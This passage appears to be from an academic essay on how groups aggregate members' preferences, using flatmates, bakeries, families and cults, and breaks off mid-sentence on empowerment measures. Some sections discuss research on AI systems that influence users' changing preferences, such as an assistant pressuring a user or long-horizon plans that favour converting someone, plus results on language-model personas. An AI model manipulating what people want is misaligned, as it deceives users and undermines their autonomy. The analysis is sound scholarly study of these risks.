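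Sam's scores are the same by symmetry, so both flatmates gain. Each lowers the probability of the other's minor interest, which makes the evening they both like best more likely. Under the linear pool, each flatmate's score falls to about −0.445, because football becomes five times as likely as Nina wants and the cinema five times as likely as Sam wants.

### When everyone can gain

Lee, Kondor and Ngo say that a member benefits from joining a group if its expected score is at least as high under the group's distribution as under its own. They then ask when all members can benefit, with at least one strictly better off.

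With linear pooling, at least one member must lose. An average of different distributions is more spread out than those distributions are on average, and spreading probability over less favoured outcomes lowers the scores.

Two members who disagree also cannot both gain when there are only two outcomes, even with logarithmic pooling, because the pooled probability always lies between their own. Suppose Nina and Sam can only stay in or go out, and Nina gives staying in a probability of 0.9 while Sam gives it 0.6. With equal weights, the pooled probability is about 0.786. Both favour staying in, so Sam gains about 0.075 because the pooled probability is higher than his, and Nina loses about 0.250 because it is lower than hers. If they had favoured different options, both would have lost.

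With three or more outcomes, there are groups in which every member strictly gains, whatever the number of members and their weights, as long as no single member has all the weight. The proof uses a group whose members share a strong favourite and each have a different minor interest, as Nina and Sam do.

Some members are incompatible whatever their weights. For example, three friends might each give 98% to a different evening and 1% to each of the other two. Each friend's score depends only on how often the group chooses her evening, and she avoids a loss only if it does so at least 98% of the time. The group cannot choose all three evenings that often, so the friends cannot all avoid a loss. Giving one friend more weight can only reduce her loss by increasing someone else's.

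These results fit the ordinary observation that people who share a main aim and differ over details often do well together, while three people with separate obsessions don't. But whether there are two outcomes or three depends on how we describe the situation. If we combine the cinema and football into "go out", Nina and Sam both give it 0.1. Their distributions are then identical, the pool is the same as either of them, and the gain they had with three outcomes disappears.

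### Splitting the members

A theory with no privileged layer should give the same result whether we build a firm from its departments or directly from its employees. Logarithmic pooling does this. If a department has a weight of 0.5 in the firm and consists of two employees with equal say, we can replace it with the two employees at weights of 0.25 each, and the firm's distribution stays the same. Linear pooling also has this property, so the property is no reason to prefer either rule.

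Welfare doesn't carry over between layers in the same way. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that a member can gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses. For example, we can split Nina into two equally weighted drives. The first puts a probability of 0.6 on the cinema, 0.3 on an evening in and 0.1 on football. The second puts about 0.995 on an evening in. Pooling the two gives Nina's original distribution. When she joins Sam, her own score rises from −0.358 to −0.318, but both drives' scores fall, the first from about −0.898 to −1.217 and the second from about −0.035 to −0.418.

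This is realistic, since a sales department may gain from a merger that leaves some of its staff worse off. But it means that "every member benefits" has no meaning until we choose which layer to count, even though the theory lets us combine agents without treating any layer as fundamental.

An agent can also be split in far too many ways. Any distribution that gives every outcome some chance is the logarithmic pool of any number of different parts, and a theorist can even fix some of the parts in advance. For example, the flatmates' distribution of 0.9375, 0.03125 and 0.03125 is also the equal-weight pool of someone with no preference and someone who would stay in about 99.8% of the time.

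Finding a set of parts that fits is therefore no evidence that an agent contains them, much as finding a desire that fits the lectern is no evidence that the lectern has it. Requiring all the parts to gain rules out many splits, including the indifferent person and the near-fanatic, and most attempts to split an agent into near-copies of itself. But it still leaves more than one possible split, because we could make Nina slightly keener on football and Sam slightly less so without changing the pool, and both would still gain. We can find out who the members of a flat or a firm are by looking, but we can't work out the members of a mind or a neural network from the mathematics.

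The paper applies its theory to personas in language models and proves two results. First, strengthening a benevolent persona while barely changing the model's overall behaviour must also strengthen an opposing one, provided that no similar persona loses weight. Second, bringing out the opposing persona and then suppressing it can reduce bad behaviour more than strengthening the benevolent one alone. The paper presents these results as a theoretical baseline that relies on approximations for small changes, and says that the "personas" needn't correspond to anything identifiable inside a real model.

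### Is log probability a fair measure of welfare?

Log probability is a reasonable description of what training pushes a neural network towards, but it is much harder to defend as a measure of how well a person or a firm is doing.

One problem is that the measure rewards certainty. Nina's highest possible score is about −0.105, which she gets if she stays in every night. On this measure, a flatmate who never let her go to the cinema again would make her better off. Her gain from living with Sam is of the same kind, since her evenings at the cinema fall from 9% to about 3%. The paper's proof about parts and wholes uses this feature, because it pools an agent with a more extreme version of itself, and the agent always gains. By the same reasoning, a recruit whose favourite pastime is already the cult's meetings gains whenever the cult makes her attend more of them.

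Whether this is a mistake depends on what the 9% means. Nina may always prefer to stay in and end up at the cinema only because she sometimes chooses badly, in which case more evenings in are better for her. Or perhaps she likes to see a film every couple of weeks, in which case she has lost something. Both explanations produce the same distribution but have opposite implications for her welfare.

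Nina also does worse with an easy-going housemate. Suppose she lives instead with someone who gives all three evenings an equal chance. With equal weights, the pool still ranks the evenings in Nina's order, but it gives staying in a probability of only about 0.703, and her expected score falls from −0.358 to −0.951. In Harsanyi's sum, a member who is indifferent between all the options has no effect on which one the group chooses, but in the pool, that indifference acts as a wish for variety and moves the probabilities closer to equal.

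The pool isn't incentive-compatible either. Nina could exaggerate her dislike of football by claiming probabilities of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001. If Sam is honest, football's share falls from about 3% to 0.3%, and her true score rises from −0.318 to about −0.198. Sam loses nearly all his football, yet his score also rises, to about −0.265, because the flatmates now stay in more often.

A deeper difficulty is that the same numbers represent both an agent's beliefs and its goals. Lee, Kondor and Ngo begin with a more general version in which an agent's welfare can differ from its log probabilities, and there everyone can gain even with two outcomes. Suppose Ada wants a park but is almost sure the council will build a road, while Raj wants a road but is almost sure it will build a park. Their equal-weight pool gives each plan an even chance, so both now expect a better result. But pooling has only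 made them more hopeful, without changing anything about the council. The impossibility with two outcomes therefore comes from using log scores, not from the nature of groups, and a gain in the general version may be only optimism.

### Can the pool have preferences about its members?

Unlike a Cartesian frame, a distribution can have outcomes that describe anything, including what people want. We could list "the recruit wants to hand out leaflets" and "the recruit wants to study medicine" as two outcomes, and a cult that gives the first a probability of 0.95 would then favour it. In this limited sense, a distribution can express the sentence that Kulveit could not write in Cartesian frames.

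The recruit also appears in the model as a member with her own distribution, but the translation doesn't link that distribution to the outcomes that mention her. The outcome "she wants to hand out leaflets" could occur while her own distribution still favoured medicine. The paper analyses an agent at a single moment, so it has no rule for how the group's success would change the member. If we recalculate the pool after her conversion, we have new inputs but no account of how they arose, as with the river council's training course.

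The pool also gets all its preferences from its members. If every member gives two outcomes the same probability, so does the group, and if every member gives one outcome a higher probability than another, the group does too. So a firm can't be a logarithmic pool of its members if it wants to keep its founder's name when nobody in it cares. The same is true of the company that bought the guard against electrocution although all three workers thought it shouldn't, at least if the outcomes are buying and not buying. A cult can want converts only if some of its members do. The group can still be more confident than any of its members, as when the flatmates together give staying in a probability of 0.9375 though neither gives it more than 0.9.

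Both the formula and the weights come from outside the model. Members don't bargain over them, as they would in coalitional agency, and the group can't decide to give a loyal member more influence. The theory therefore describes well how a fixed set of influences combines, but it is a poor model of a group that is changing its own composition.

### What a better formalism would have to prove

A group and its members can be the same type of mathematical object. Both formalisms achieve this, but they do so by leaving things out. Cartesian frames have no goals. The probabilistic theory doesn't separate beliefs from goals, and it gives a group no way to change its members.

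To settle the question for groups like firms and cults, a formalism would need a theorem about agents whose beliefs and goals can vary independently. The theorem would have to state conditions under which such agents form a group with beliefs and goals of the same kind, and show that the result doesn't depend on whether we first sort the members into departments. Critch's example of a household robot shows why this is difficult. When the robot's owners disagree about the facts, no single utility function with fixed weights describes its goals.

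The formalism would also have to allow a group's actions to change its members' beliefs and goals. That requires a proof that the definitions are consistent, because a firm and its employees may each have goals about what the other wants.

Finally, it would need a theorem that connects the mathematics to behaviour. The theorem would have to show that the distribution or utility function assigned to a group predicts what the group will do when circumstances change, because a formula can assign one without predicting anything. This is the causal test of Jørgensen and colleagues, and their simulated countries that maximise total utility provably pass it. A comparable proof for a cult would have to cover changes that the cult makes to its members, and show that the same kind of object still predicts the behaviour of both the cult and the recruit after she has changed her mind.

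## How can a group's preferences refer to its members' preferences?

An aggregation theorist can reply to Kulveit that if a firm cares what its employees want, then what they want is part of the outcome, and the theorist only has to describe outcomes more fully. Standard theory allows this. Stirling's *Conditional Game Theory* quotes Arrow's 1951 assumption that each individual orders social states "by whatever standards he deems relevant". Gintis (2005) argues that rational choice theory requires only consistent preferences over the appropriate set of options, so people can have preferences about one another.

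### Putting wishes into the outcomes

Suppose a bakery employs one baker, Dev, and must decide whether to open on Sundays. Dev may want it to open or to stay closed, so there are four outcomes. Two different bakeries might score them like this:

| Outcome | Caring bakery | Shaping bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Opens, and Dev wants it open | 10 | 10 |
| Opens, and Dev wants it closed | 7 | 7 |
| Stays closed, and Dev wants it open | 4 | 7 |
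| Stays closed, and Dev wants it closed | 7 | 4 |

The caring bakery, like the caring family, adds 3 points if Dev gets what he wants. The shaping bakery, like the cult, adds 3 points if Dev wants Sunday opening, whether or not he gets it. As long as the shop opens on Sundays, the two bakeries have the same scores. If a flood closes the shop for a season, the caring bakery scores higher if Dev stops wanting Sunday opening, while the shaping bakery still scores higher if he wants it. With the larger set of outcomes, we can therefore state the difference exactly and get an idea of how to observe it.

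It also reveals a problem with the caring bakery. If the shop is going to open anyway, changing Dev's mind raises the bakery's score from 7 to 10. The caring family had no reason to do this, because the daughter's wishes were fixed in its model. Once wishes are part of the outcome, a group that counts only satisfied wishes has a reason to give its members wishes that are easy to satisfy. We could tell the bakery to ignore any wish it planted, but then the outcomes would also have to record how Dev got his wishes.

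### Wishes about each other's wishes

Dev may also care what the bakery wants. He might prefer an employer that wants to make good bread to one that only wants money, even if both sell the same loaves. The outcomes he compares must then include the bakery's preferences, which are about outcomes that include his own preferences.

Counting the possible rankings shows why this causes trouble. Ignoring ties, Dev can rank the two events in 2 ways, so the bakery has 2 × 2 = 4 outcomes (each an event paired with one of Dev's rankings), which it can rank in 24 ways. If Dev cares which of these 24 rankings the bakery has, he faces 2 × 24 = 48 outcomes, which he can rank in about 10⁶¹ ways. But the bakery's four outcomes covered only two of Dev's rankings, so the bakery needs a longer list of outcomes, and then Dev does too. The lists keep growing because each side would need more possible rankings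 than the other.

*Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), a study of how preferences evolve when some players can deceive others, avoids this problem by starting from a fixed list of labels. Each label has a utility function that can refer to any label on the list. For example, Dev could be a "craftsman" or a "clock-watcher", and the bakery could be "traditional" or "commercial". A traditional bakery gets 3 extra points for employing a craftsman, and a craftsman gets 2 extra points for working in a traditional bakery. These definitions can safely refer to each other because both are listed in one short table. However, the theorist must decide in advance which preferences are possible.

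Some labels are also arbitrary. Suppose reds are generous to reds and selfish to blues, while blues are generous to blues and selfish to reds. The description would still fit if we swapped the colours. A red therefore cares about a partner's label, not anything else the partner wants.

Bergemann, Morris and Takahashi, in *Interdependent Preferences and Strategic Distinguishability*, instead build up preferences in steps. They start with an agent's unconditional preferences, then add its preferences conditional on unconditional ones, and so on. In such a scheme, reds and blues look alike at the first step, so nobody can treat them differently at the second step or any later one.

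In *Interdependent preference models as a theory of intentions*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2016) describe people by behavioral types, which combine observable characteristics with a personality. They define a canonical space of these types and a condition for when a list of types is equivalent to part of it. One person's preferences can then depend on another person's type. Dev might work late for a generous employer but refuse to for a calculating one, even though both pay him the same bonus. Gul and Pesendorfer use this framework to distinguish true generosity from strategic generosity, such as a bonus that an employer pays only to get more work. Kulveit wanted a similar distinction between groups that are kind to their members and groups that merely need them.

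But a preference can depend on what someone wants without being about what they want. For example, Dev may want to help his employer if it is generous, without caring whether it is generous. This kind of dependence fits the caring bakery, which adjusts its plans to Dev's wishes, better than it fits the shaping bakery.

Preferences about another agent's type matter when agents choose their partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023) describes "parochial" agents, which get utility only from partners of their own type and, with such a partner, try to maximise the pair's joint payoff. Wang and Wu prove that parochial agents earn at least as much on average as any competing type, even when nobody can observe types directly. Parochial agents lose nothing by leaving a partner of another type, so they end up with one another and cooperate efficiently. Their preference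 is about what a partner wants, but they satisfy it by choosing partners, not by changing them. A firm has this kind of preference if it hires only loyal people, but modelling a firm that trains people to be loyal requires types that can change.

### Influence in one direction

Stirling avoids the circularity by forbidding it. In a conditional game, what one member wants can depend on what another most wants, but influence never runs in a circle. In Stirling's example, three people buy a car together. We can call them Pia, who chooses the model, Quentin, who chooses between a domestic and a foreign manufacturer, and Rosa, who chooses the colour. Pia's preferences don't depend on anyone else's. Quentin's depend on which car Pia wants most:

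| Car Pia might want most | Pia's utility | Quentin's utility for domestic | Quentin's utility for foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic convertible | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Foreign convertible | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Domestic sedan | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Foreign sedan | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Stirling proves that, under certain principles, such utilities must combine in the same way as probabilities. One principle is that if some members prefer an option and the rest are indifferent, the group must not prefer the opposite. Another is that two descriptions of the group that contain the same information must give the same result.

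If Pia chooses a convertible and Quentin a foreign manufacturer, the pair's score is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.27. A domestic convertible scores 0.23. Rosa's utility for green is 0.7 if the car is a foreign convertible and 0.9 if it is a domestic one. Multiplying these by the pair's scores gives a group score of 0.189 for the green foreign convertible and about 0.207 for the green domestic one, which is the highest of all the options. But Quentin's own overall score is slightly higher for a foreign manufacturer (0.51) than for a domestic one (0.49). Stirling's procedure for compromise sets a minimum for each member as well as for the group, and it selects the green foreign convertible.

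A conditional game also scores combinations of wishes. The group may be more harmonious if Pia wants a red foreign convertible and Quentin a green domestic sedan than if their wishes are swapped. This brings the model fairly close to the shaping bakery, because the group ranks what its members might want. But the ranking measures only how little their wishes conflict, and it comes from the members' own conditional preferences. A cult wants its recruits to have a particular wish, and might accept more conflict among them to get it, preferring recruits who quarrel about leaflets to recruits who agree about medicine.

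The ban on circular influence excludes a firm that trains employees who later set its goals. We could avoid this by giving each preference a date. The firm's aims in January influence what employees want in June, which in turn influences the firm's aims in December. If the January firm and the December firm count as separate members, no influence is circular. This would represent a process that fixed aggregation rules leave out, but the firm's wish in January for loyal employees in June would still have to be a preference over larger outcomes. The model can also become unwieldy. If all three car buyers cared about every feature, they would have to specify 584 numbers between them, instead of the 20 in the simplified example.

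### Utilities that refer to one another

Circles are easier to handle when each side cares only about how well the other is doing overall. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, supposes that each person's utility depends on their own consumption and on other people's utilities, and asks when such a system determines a unique utility for everyone. We can apply this to a firm F with two employees, A and B:

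U_F = u_F + 0.5(U_A + U_B)

U_A = u_A + *b*U_F

U_B = u_B + *b*U_F

A small *u* is what each gets from its own affairs, such as profit for the firm or pay and free time for an employee. A capital U is a total that includes concern for others, and *b* measures the employees' loyalty. Substituting the employees' totals into the firm's gives

U_F = (u_F + 0.5u_A + 0.5u_B) / (1 − *b*)

If u_F is 10, u_A is 4 and u_B is 2, the top of this fraction is 13, and the totals are:

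| Loyalty *b* | U_F | U_A | U_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 21.7 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| 0.8 | 65 | 56 | 54 |

The totals grow because the firm's satisfaction raises its employees' satisfaction, which raises the firm's again. At *b* = 0.8, one extra unit of profit raises the firm's total by 1 at first, then by another 0.8 through the employees' satisfaction, then by 0.64 and so on, adding up to 5.

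At *b* = 1, the echoes don't shrink, and the equations require U_F = 13 + U_F, which has no solution. When *b* is above 1, there is a solution again, but with the opposite sign. At *b* = 1.5, U_F is −26, and each extra unit of profit lowers it by 2, even though everyone is supposed to like profit.

These problems don't depend on the details of the firm. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) discusses similar examples by earlier economists. If each of two people has a utility equal to 1 plus the other's, there is no solution. If each has a utility equal to the square root of the other's, there are two solutions, one with both utilities at 0 and one with both at 1. Bergstrom shows that well-behaved systems fit the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. Roughly, after a suitable choice of units, each agent's own term must outweigh the combined influence of everyone else's, which in the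 firm means that *b* must be less than 1.

### Does loyalty make anyone better off?

Raising *b* from 0 to 0.8 multiplies the firm's total by 5 and A's by 14, but profits, pay and free time don't change. Even if u_A falls to 0, A's total at *b* = 0.8 is 44, eleven times A's total when A was disloyal and u_A was 4. Someone who treated these totals as measures of welfare could conclude that a firm should make its employees loyal instead of paying them.

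Comparing totals across different values of *b* is a mistake, because each value gives different utility functions. For the firm, changing *b* while keeping it below 1 only changes the units. Its total is always a positive multiple of u_F + 0.5u_A + 0.5u_B, so the firm still ranks profits and pay the same way when changing *b* raises its total from 13 to 65.

A's preferences change with *b*. At *b* = 0, A's total is u_A. At *b* = 0.8, it is 3u_A + 4u_F + 2u_B, so A would give up a unit of u_A for any gain in profit above 0.75. The totals of 4 and 56 come from different sets of preferences, and the equations provide no common scale for comparing them. Totals at the same value of *b* can be compared. At *b* = 0.8, even a loyal A prefers to keep u_A at 4 rather than have it fall to 0, because the fall would reduce A's total from 56 to 44.

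Loyalty can bring real gains if it changes what people do. Suppose each employee can work harder, which costs that employee 1 unit and raises profit by 1.5. At *b* = 0.4, A's total falls from about 12.7 to 12.3 if A alone works harder, so A doesn't, and neither does B, for the same reason. But everyone would gain if both worked harder: A's total would rise to 13, B's to 11 and the firm's to 25. When *b* is above 0.5, each employee prefers to work harder whatever the other does.

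We can measure the firm's gain without changing units. When both employees work harder, u_F + 0.5u_A + 0.5u_B rises from 13 to 15, so the firm would give up to 2 units of profit to raise *b* from 0.4 to 0.6. This is a genuine but instrumental preference about its members. Raising *b* from 0.6 to 0.8 would be worth nothing to the firm, although its total would double.

Ray and Vohra prove that, under certain conditions, nobody can gain in any equilibrium without someone else losing, whether people love or hate one another. Each person's actions must affect others only through that person's own utility, and the resulting system must be continuous and have a unique, stable solution, even when we fix some people's utilities. But A's effort changes the firm's profit directly, as well as through A's utility, so the theorem doesn't apply here and doesn't make such training unnecessary. Ray and Vohra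 don't suggest that most situations meet their conditions.

In these equations, the firm counts how well its members are doing by their own preferences, as the caring bakery does. The equations don't make the firm want loyalty, because *b* is a fixed number, not an outcome. If the firm could choose *b* to maximise U_F, it would push *b* as close to 1 as it could, which would raise U_F but gain the firm nothing else.

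### Counting concern for others

Adding the totals together also causes double counting, because A's total at *b* = 0.8 already includes 2u_B and B's total counts B's affairs again. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, reports that Paul Milgrom raised this objection to including concern for others in welfare analysis.

Mori describes an outcome as a list of what happens to each person. Suppose a choice changes only the recruit's outcome. She gets 1 unit from studying medicine and 0 from handing out leaflets, while each of the cult's 20 other members gets 0.1 units if she hands out leaflets. The total favours the leaflets by 2 to 1. Mori's principle of individual sovereignty instead requires the group to follow the recruit's preference whenever only her own outcome is at stake.

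If everyone, including the group, maximises expected utility, and each person's concern for others is separable from their concern for themselves, sovereignty implies that the group's utility is a weighted sum of what members want for themselves. Their concern for others can affect only the weights. Mori suggests setting these weights by geometric mean when everyone has at least some concern for everyone else and accepts each person's own view of what is good for them. For example, if one member counts A four times as much as B, another twice as much and a third equally, the group counts A twice as much as B.

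This protects the recruit much as Sen wanted to protect Prude, but it means giving up the principle that the group must follow unanimous preferences. Keeping that principle has the opposite effect. Mori cites a result by Eden and Piacquadio that a welfare function which rises with every person's total utility depends almost entirely on people's concern for others.

Like the aggregation rules, sovereignty doesn't protect the recruit from conversion, because it respects whatever she wants once converted. Mori's model covers preferences about what happens to other people, and the firm's equations cover preferences about how well other people are doing. To express preferences about what other people want, both would need the larger outcomes, which include people's preferences.

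### Selfish children and a caring parent

A group that cares about its members might not need to change what they want. In 1974 the economist Gary Becker argued, in what he called the rotten kid theorem, that a caring head of a family can get even selfish members to act in the family's interest.

Suppose a parent earns 80, and two selfish children, Tom and Lucy, earn 20 each. The parent always gives the children enough money that all three end up with the same amount, in this case 40. Tom could do something that earns him an extra 10 but costs Lucy 16. The family's income would fall from 120 to 114, and each of them would have 38 after the parent's gifts. Tom therefore chooses not to do it, even though he doesn't care about Lucy.

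*The Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 2005) sets out conditions under which every child does best by maximising the family's income. The children act first, and the parent then divides the money. The children care only about how much they can consume, and the parent gives each of them something, and gives each of them more when the family's income is higher.

The theorem often fails when children care about anything besides consumption, as Bergstrom first showed in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989). For example, suppose a parent has £100 to divide between Tom and Lucy if Tom works, but only £54 if he doesn't. If Tom works, each pound is worth 1 unit of utility to either child. If he doesn't, he enjoys his money more because his days are free, so each pound is worth 2 units to him but still 1 to Lucy. The parent maximises the sum of the square roots of the children's utilities,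 which favours equality but also giving money to whoever gets more utility from it.

| | Tom's money | Lucy's money | Tom's utility | Lucy's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom works | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Tom has his days free | 36 | 18 | 72 | 18 |

Tom stops working because he knows that once he has worked, the parent will prefer an equal split. By choosing leisure, he makes it cheaper for the parent to raise his utility than Lucy's. Both children would have been better off if Tom had worked and the parent had given him 75 and Lucy 25.

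Bergstrom found the general condition for avoiding this problem. Each child's utility must have the form A(*a*)*x* + B(*a*), where *x* is the child's spending and *a* is everything the family members do. B can differ between children, but A must be the same for all of them, so that nobody can make money more valuable to themselves than to a sibling, as Tom does with his free days.

The order in which members act also matters. If Tom can spend all his savings this year and rely on his parent to rescue him next year, he may well do so. Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma. Dijkstra (2002) points out in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* that the rotten kid theorem requires the selfish members to act before the caring one, while solving the Samaritan's dilemma requires the caring one to act first. A firm that sets pay in advance and then pays bonuses at the end of the year combines the two orders.

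Becker's parent, like the caring bakery, cares how well the children do and takes their tastes as given. When the theorem holds, a parent who wants only good behaviour doesn't need to make the children less selfish, and a firm in that position could skip loyalty training. When the theorem fails, caring about one member can be a reason to change another's tastes. For example, if Tom lost his special enjoyment of free days, he would go back to work, and Lucy's utility would rise from 18 to 50.

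## How can one tell whether membership benefits people or captures them?

If Tom lost his special enjoyment of free days, Lucy would gain, but whether Tom would gain depends on whether we ask him before or after the change. The same problem makes cults hard to judge. The recruit who wanted to study medicine now wants to hand out leaflets, and she is glad she joined. Some groups, such as good schools, improve their members' lives partly by changing what they want. A group captures its members when it gains power to pursue its own goals by reducing their power to pursue theirs.

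### Contentment and sour grapes

The simplest standard is the recruit's own opinion, because she knows her life better than anyone else and anyone who overrules her needs a good reason. But people's opinions of their lives depend on what they have learned to expect. Sen cites a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although Sen thought the widows were probably in worse health.

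Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wishes that adjust to poor options. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster objects to how the fox's preference changes. The change happens without his choosing or noticing it, and it relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Elster contrasts this with people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have.

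Elster's account fits the widows better than the recruit. The recruit could still have gone to medical school when she began to lose interest in it, so she wasn't consoling herself for losing the option. A cult can give someone a new wish while the old option is still open.

Martha Nussbaum looks at what people are able to do instead of how they came to want it. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she lists ten central capabilities that every society should secure, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's surroundings. People needn't use these capabilities. Someone who fasts and someone who has no food may eat equally little, but only the first has the capability to be well nourished. By this standard, the recruit may choose to give up medicine, but the cult wrongs her if it leaves her unable to get an education.

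Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns against assuming that people with adaptive preferences can't think for themselves. A woman who eats last so that her sons can eat more may be making a sensible bargain if she will depend on them in old age. She needs better options more than she needs her thinking corrected. Khader still treats a preference as suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing and that person would probably give it up under better conditions. She thinks outsiders should talk with the person to find out whether this is the case, rather than decide for her.

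This suggests a practical test, which is to give the recruit an income, a room of her own and a few months with her old friends, and see whether she goes back to the cult. If she does, that is some evidence in the cult's favour. But the time with her friends may also change her wishes again, in which case the test doesn't show what she wanted all along.

### Eight ways to score a year

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight standards for deciding which of a person's changing wishes an AI system should serve. A group that can change what its members want faces the same choice.

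Models of decisions over time usually contain a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each situation, and a reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change and let actions influence how it changes. A plan then no longer has a single score, because the same step may score differently under a person's earlier wishes than under their later ones.

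Suppose a group can leave the recruit to study medicine for twelve months or get her to hand out leaflets for twelve months. One month of leaflets is enough to convert her. Before conversion, she scores a month of medicine at 6 and a month of leaflets at 1. Afterwards, she scores them at 0 and 9. The eight standards give these results:

| Standard | Scores that count | Left alone | Recruited |
|---|---|---|---|
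| Real-time | Her wishes in each month | 72 | 100 |
| Final | Her wishes at the end of the year | 72 | 108 |
| Initial | Her wishes at the start | 72 | 12 |
| Natural shifts | The wishes she would have had if left alone | 72 | 12 |
| Constrained real-time | Her wishes in each month, but no plan may influence them | 72 | Not allowed |
| Myopic | Her present wishes, for the next month only | 6 | 1 |
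| Privileged | One set of wishes, chosen as the correct one | 72 or 0 | 12 or 108 |
| Unambiguous | All her possible wishes, each of which must rate the plan at least as high as being left alone | Allowed | Not allowed |

Five of the eight standards clearly favour leaving the recruit alone. But the medical student who discovered music at university could have the same scores, with music in place of leaflets, and following those five standards would have kept the student in medicine. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a man who hates conspiracy theories until he has seen enough of them. The same mathematics also fits a story in which the influence seems desirable.

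Judging by earlier preferences doesn't even rule out pressure. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. If his AI assistant motivates him to become one, he will hate it. Yet by the standard of his initial wishes, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there. Parents can apply the same pressure by holding a daughter to the career she chose at 18.

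Real-time scoring fails differently, because it adds up scores from two sets of wishes that may have no common scale, like the employees' totals at different levels of loyalty. It also favours conversion whenever the group plans far enough ahead. Over two months, recruiting the student scores 1 + 9 = 10 and leaving her alone scores 12. Over three months, recruiting her scores 19 and leaving her alone scores 18. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that a long enough plan will include the change if life after it scores higher on average than the best life without it. Planning only a short way ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem, because some harmful influence brings immediate gains. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks right away but loses readers' trust later.

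One could judge membership by what the recruit would want if she were fully informed and thought clearly. Many philosophers find this standard appealing, but someone has to decide what counts as being informed, and the cult will insist that anyone who really understood its teachings would hand out leaflets.

Carroll and colleagues propose the unambiguous standard themselves. It permits influence that every version of the person would welcome, such as teaching the recruit to drive if she would value it both before and after conversion. If several plans qualify, it rules out any plan when another is better for some version of her and worse for none. The standard is too cautious, since in many cases the only plan that qualifies is to do nothing. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for families and schools, because there is no natural way for a child's wishes to develop if nobody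 brings the child up.

The model leaves out what people think about being changed. The recruit might have said when she joined that she never wanted to become someone who doesn't call her mother. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score such changes directly. They also suggest that the changing reward function could represent a collective's preferences, which would bring the model closer to hierarchical agency. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on their work and argues that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable. It aims to govern influence responsibly rather than guarantee neutrality. That seems right for groups too, but it still requires a way to tell good influence from bad.

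### The price of leaving

Perhaps it doesn't matter what members want as long as they can leave. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argued in the 1990s that a liberal society should let even illiberal groups run their own affairs if their members are free to leave. Susan Moller Okin replied that this freedom isn't worth much to girls who grow up with little schooling and nobody outside the group to turn to.

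Property can matter as much as schooling to whether members are able to leave. Hutterites, a Christian group who farm in colonies, own everything in common. A colony in Manitoba expelled some members who had joined another church, and they sued for a share of its assets. In 1970, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that they were entitled to nothing. Members of such a colony are legally free to leave, but even after a lifetime of work, they would have almost no money when they left.

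A member might lose a lot by leaving a group either because it is good for her or because it has made her alternatives worse, so the size of the loss isn't enough to measure how free she is to leave. Suppose life in a happy family is worth 8 to someone and life outside would be worth 5. She would lose 3 by leaving. She would also lose 3 by leaving a cult in which life is worth 5, if the cult has taken her savings and reduced the value of life outside from 5 to 2. It is better to ask whether the group has made her alternatives worse, but that test would miss a cult that left her savings and friendships untouched and simply persuaded her that she has no reason to go.

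### Bits of influence

Another approach is to measure the range of outcomes that a member can bring about. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed such a measure in 2005 for animals and robots. They treat an agent's actions as a message sent into the world and what it later senses as the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

Empowerment = max I(*A*; *S*)

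*A* is the agent's sequence of actions, and *S* is what it senses afterwards. I(*A*; *S*) is the mutual information between them, which is how many bits one could learn about the actions from their results. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

Suppose the recruit can spend Saturdays going to a class, visiting her parents, working in a shop or handing out leaflets, and she always succeeds. Four distinguishable results give her log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If the cult turns her back whenever she sets out for her parents' house or the shop, those two actions have the same result, and she has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If she ends up in the meeting hall whatever she does, she has none. Unreliability also lowers her empowerment. With two options that each work 90% of the time and otherwise lead to the other's result, she would have about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

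If the cult persuades her to spend every Saturday on leaflets, her empowerment is still 2 bits, because the formula depends on what she could do, not on what she wants. Some researchers use a variant, effective empowerment, based on how the agent actually behaves. If she divides her Saturdays evenly among the four activities, her effective empowerment is 2 bits. If she hands out leaflets on 97% of them and does each of the other three activities on 1%, it falls to about 0.24 bits. But a pianist who practises on 97% of Saturdays gets the same score, so the variant measures how single-minded someone is, regardless of the cause.

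Both versions also count options that nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can help a person in one of two ways over three steps. It can give her a board of seven switches but block all four of her possible goals. She can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. Or it can freeze the switches and leave the goals open. She can then reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or none at all, which makes 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would give her the switches. Likewise, a cult could score high on empowerment by offering its members hundreds of chants to choose from, even if it forbade them to study.

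Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure based on goals. For each goal that a person might have, the measure uses *C*, the probability that she would achieve it if she tried. Her power is

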